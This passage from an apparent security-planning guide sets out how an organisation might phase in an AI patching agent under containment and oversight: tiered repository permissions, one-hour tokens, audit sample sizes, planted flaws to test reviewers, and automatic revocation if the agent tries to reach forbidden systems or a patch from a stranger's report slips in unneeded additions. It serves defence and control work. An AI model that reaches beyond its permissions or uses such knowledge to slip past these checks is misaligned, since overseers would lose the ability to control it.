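Suppose the organisation has 300 internal tools, 150 ordinary services and 50 critical repositories, including its login system, payment code and build pipeline. It has 15 hours a week to review an agent's patches. These numbers are invented, but the order of steps follows the official advice to start with low-risk work.

| Repositories | Permissions at first | Possible later permissions | Lasting limit |
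|---|---|---|---|
| 300 internal tools | Read all; propose patches in 50 | Propose in all; automatic merge for simple repairs | A person starts each release |
| 150 services | Read | Propose | A person approves each merge |
| 50 critical | Read, using reports from staff only | Propose | Two people approve each merge |

The agent runs in containers without secrets and receives a one-hour token for a single repository. It can't edit workflows, branch protection or logs. A separate program submits at most 20 pull requests a week, each of which has been shown to block the proof-of-concept exploit and its variants and has passed the project's tests. Developers mark any patch that began with a stranger's report, so reviewers know to look for additions the repair didn't need.

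Before allowing automatic merges for one narrow kind of repair, such as adding a missing length check, the organisation should audit patches of that kind more thoroughly than ordinary review does. If 300 patches contain no serious error, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. At 20 patches a week, reaching 300 takes 15 weeks, or longer if some of the patches are of other kinds. Twenty patches without a serious error would be far too few, because the error rate could still be as high as 14%. If the audit finds one serious error, the organisation needs about 475 patches in total to support the same 1% limit.

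A 1% error rate would mean up to ten bad patches in every 1,000 automatic merges. The organisation might accept that for internal tools but not for its login system. The audit also provides little evidence about other kinds of repair, or about flaws that take years to discover. When the organisation allows automatic merges, it should give merge permission to the separate program, not the agent. That program can then refuse any patch that isn't of the approved kind or that began with a stranger's report.

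The reviewers need testing as well. The organisation could plant 40 realistic flaws among the patches, ensure that they can never be merged, and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 32, their true detection rate is probably between 65% and 90%. If they find far fewer, the organisation would have reason to reduce the weekly limit before giving the agent more repositories.

Some events should reduce the agent's permissions automatically, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend for unexpected behaviour. If the agent tries to reach a forbidden system, or someone uses its token from an unfamiliar address, the broker should stop issuing tokens until a person has investigated. If a serious error turns up after an automatic merge, that kind of repair should require human approval again, and staff should search the agent's earlier patches for the same mistake.

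A new model or a major change to the instructions also makes the earlier evidence much less relevant. The agent should then go back to only proposing patches. A run of 60 patches without a serious error would support an error rate below about 5%, which might justify wider use for proposals, but automatic merging would again require all 300 patches. The organisation should require its supplier to announce such changes in advance or let the organisation stay on the old version during the audit.

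If the supplier reports a break-in, the organisation should revoke every credential the agent could use before issuing any replacements, which Aqua failed to do. This would pause the agent's scans and repairs, but the organisation's software would keep running. Staff can rehearse the revocation in the first month, while the agent has few permissions, and measure how long they take to shut it out of all 500 repositories.
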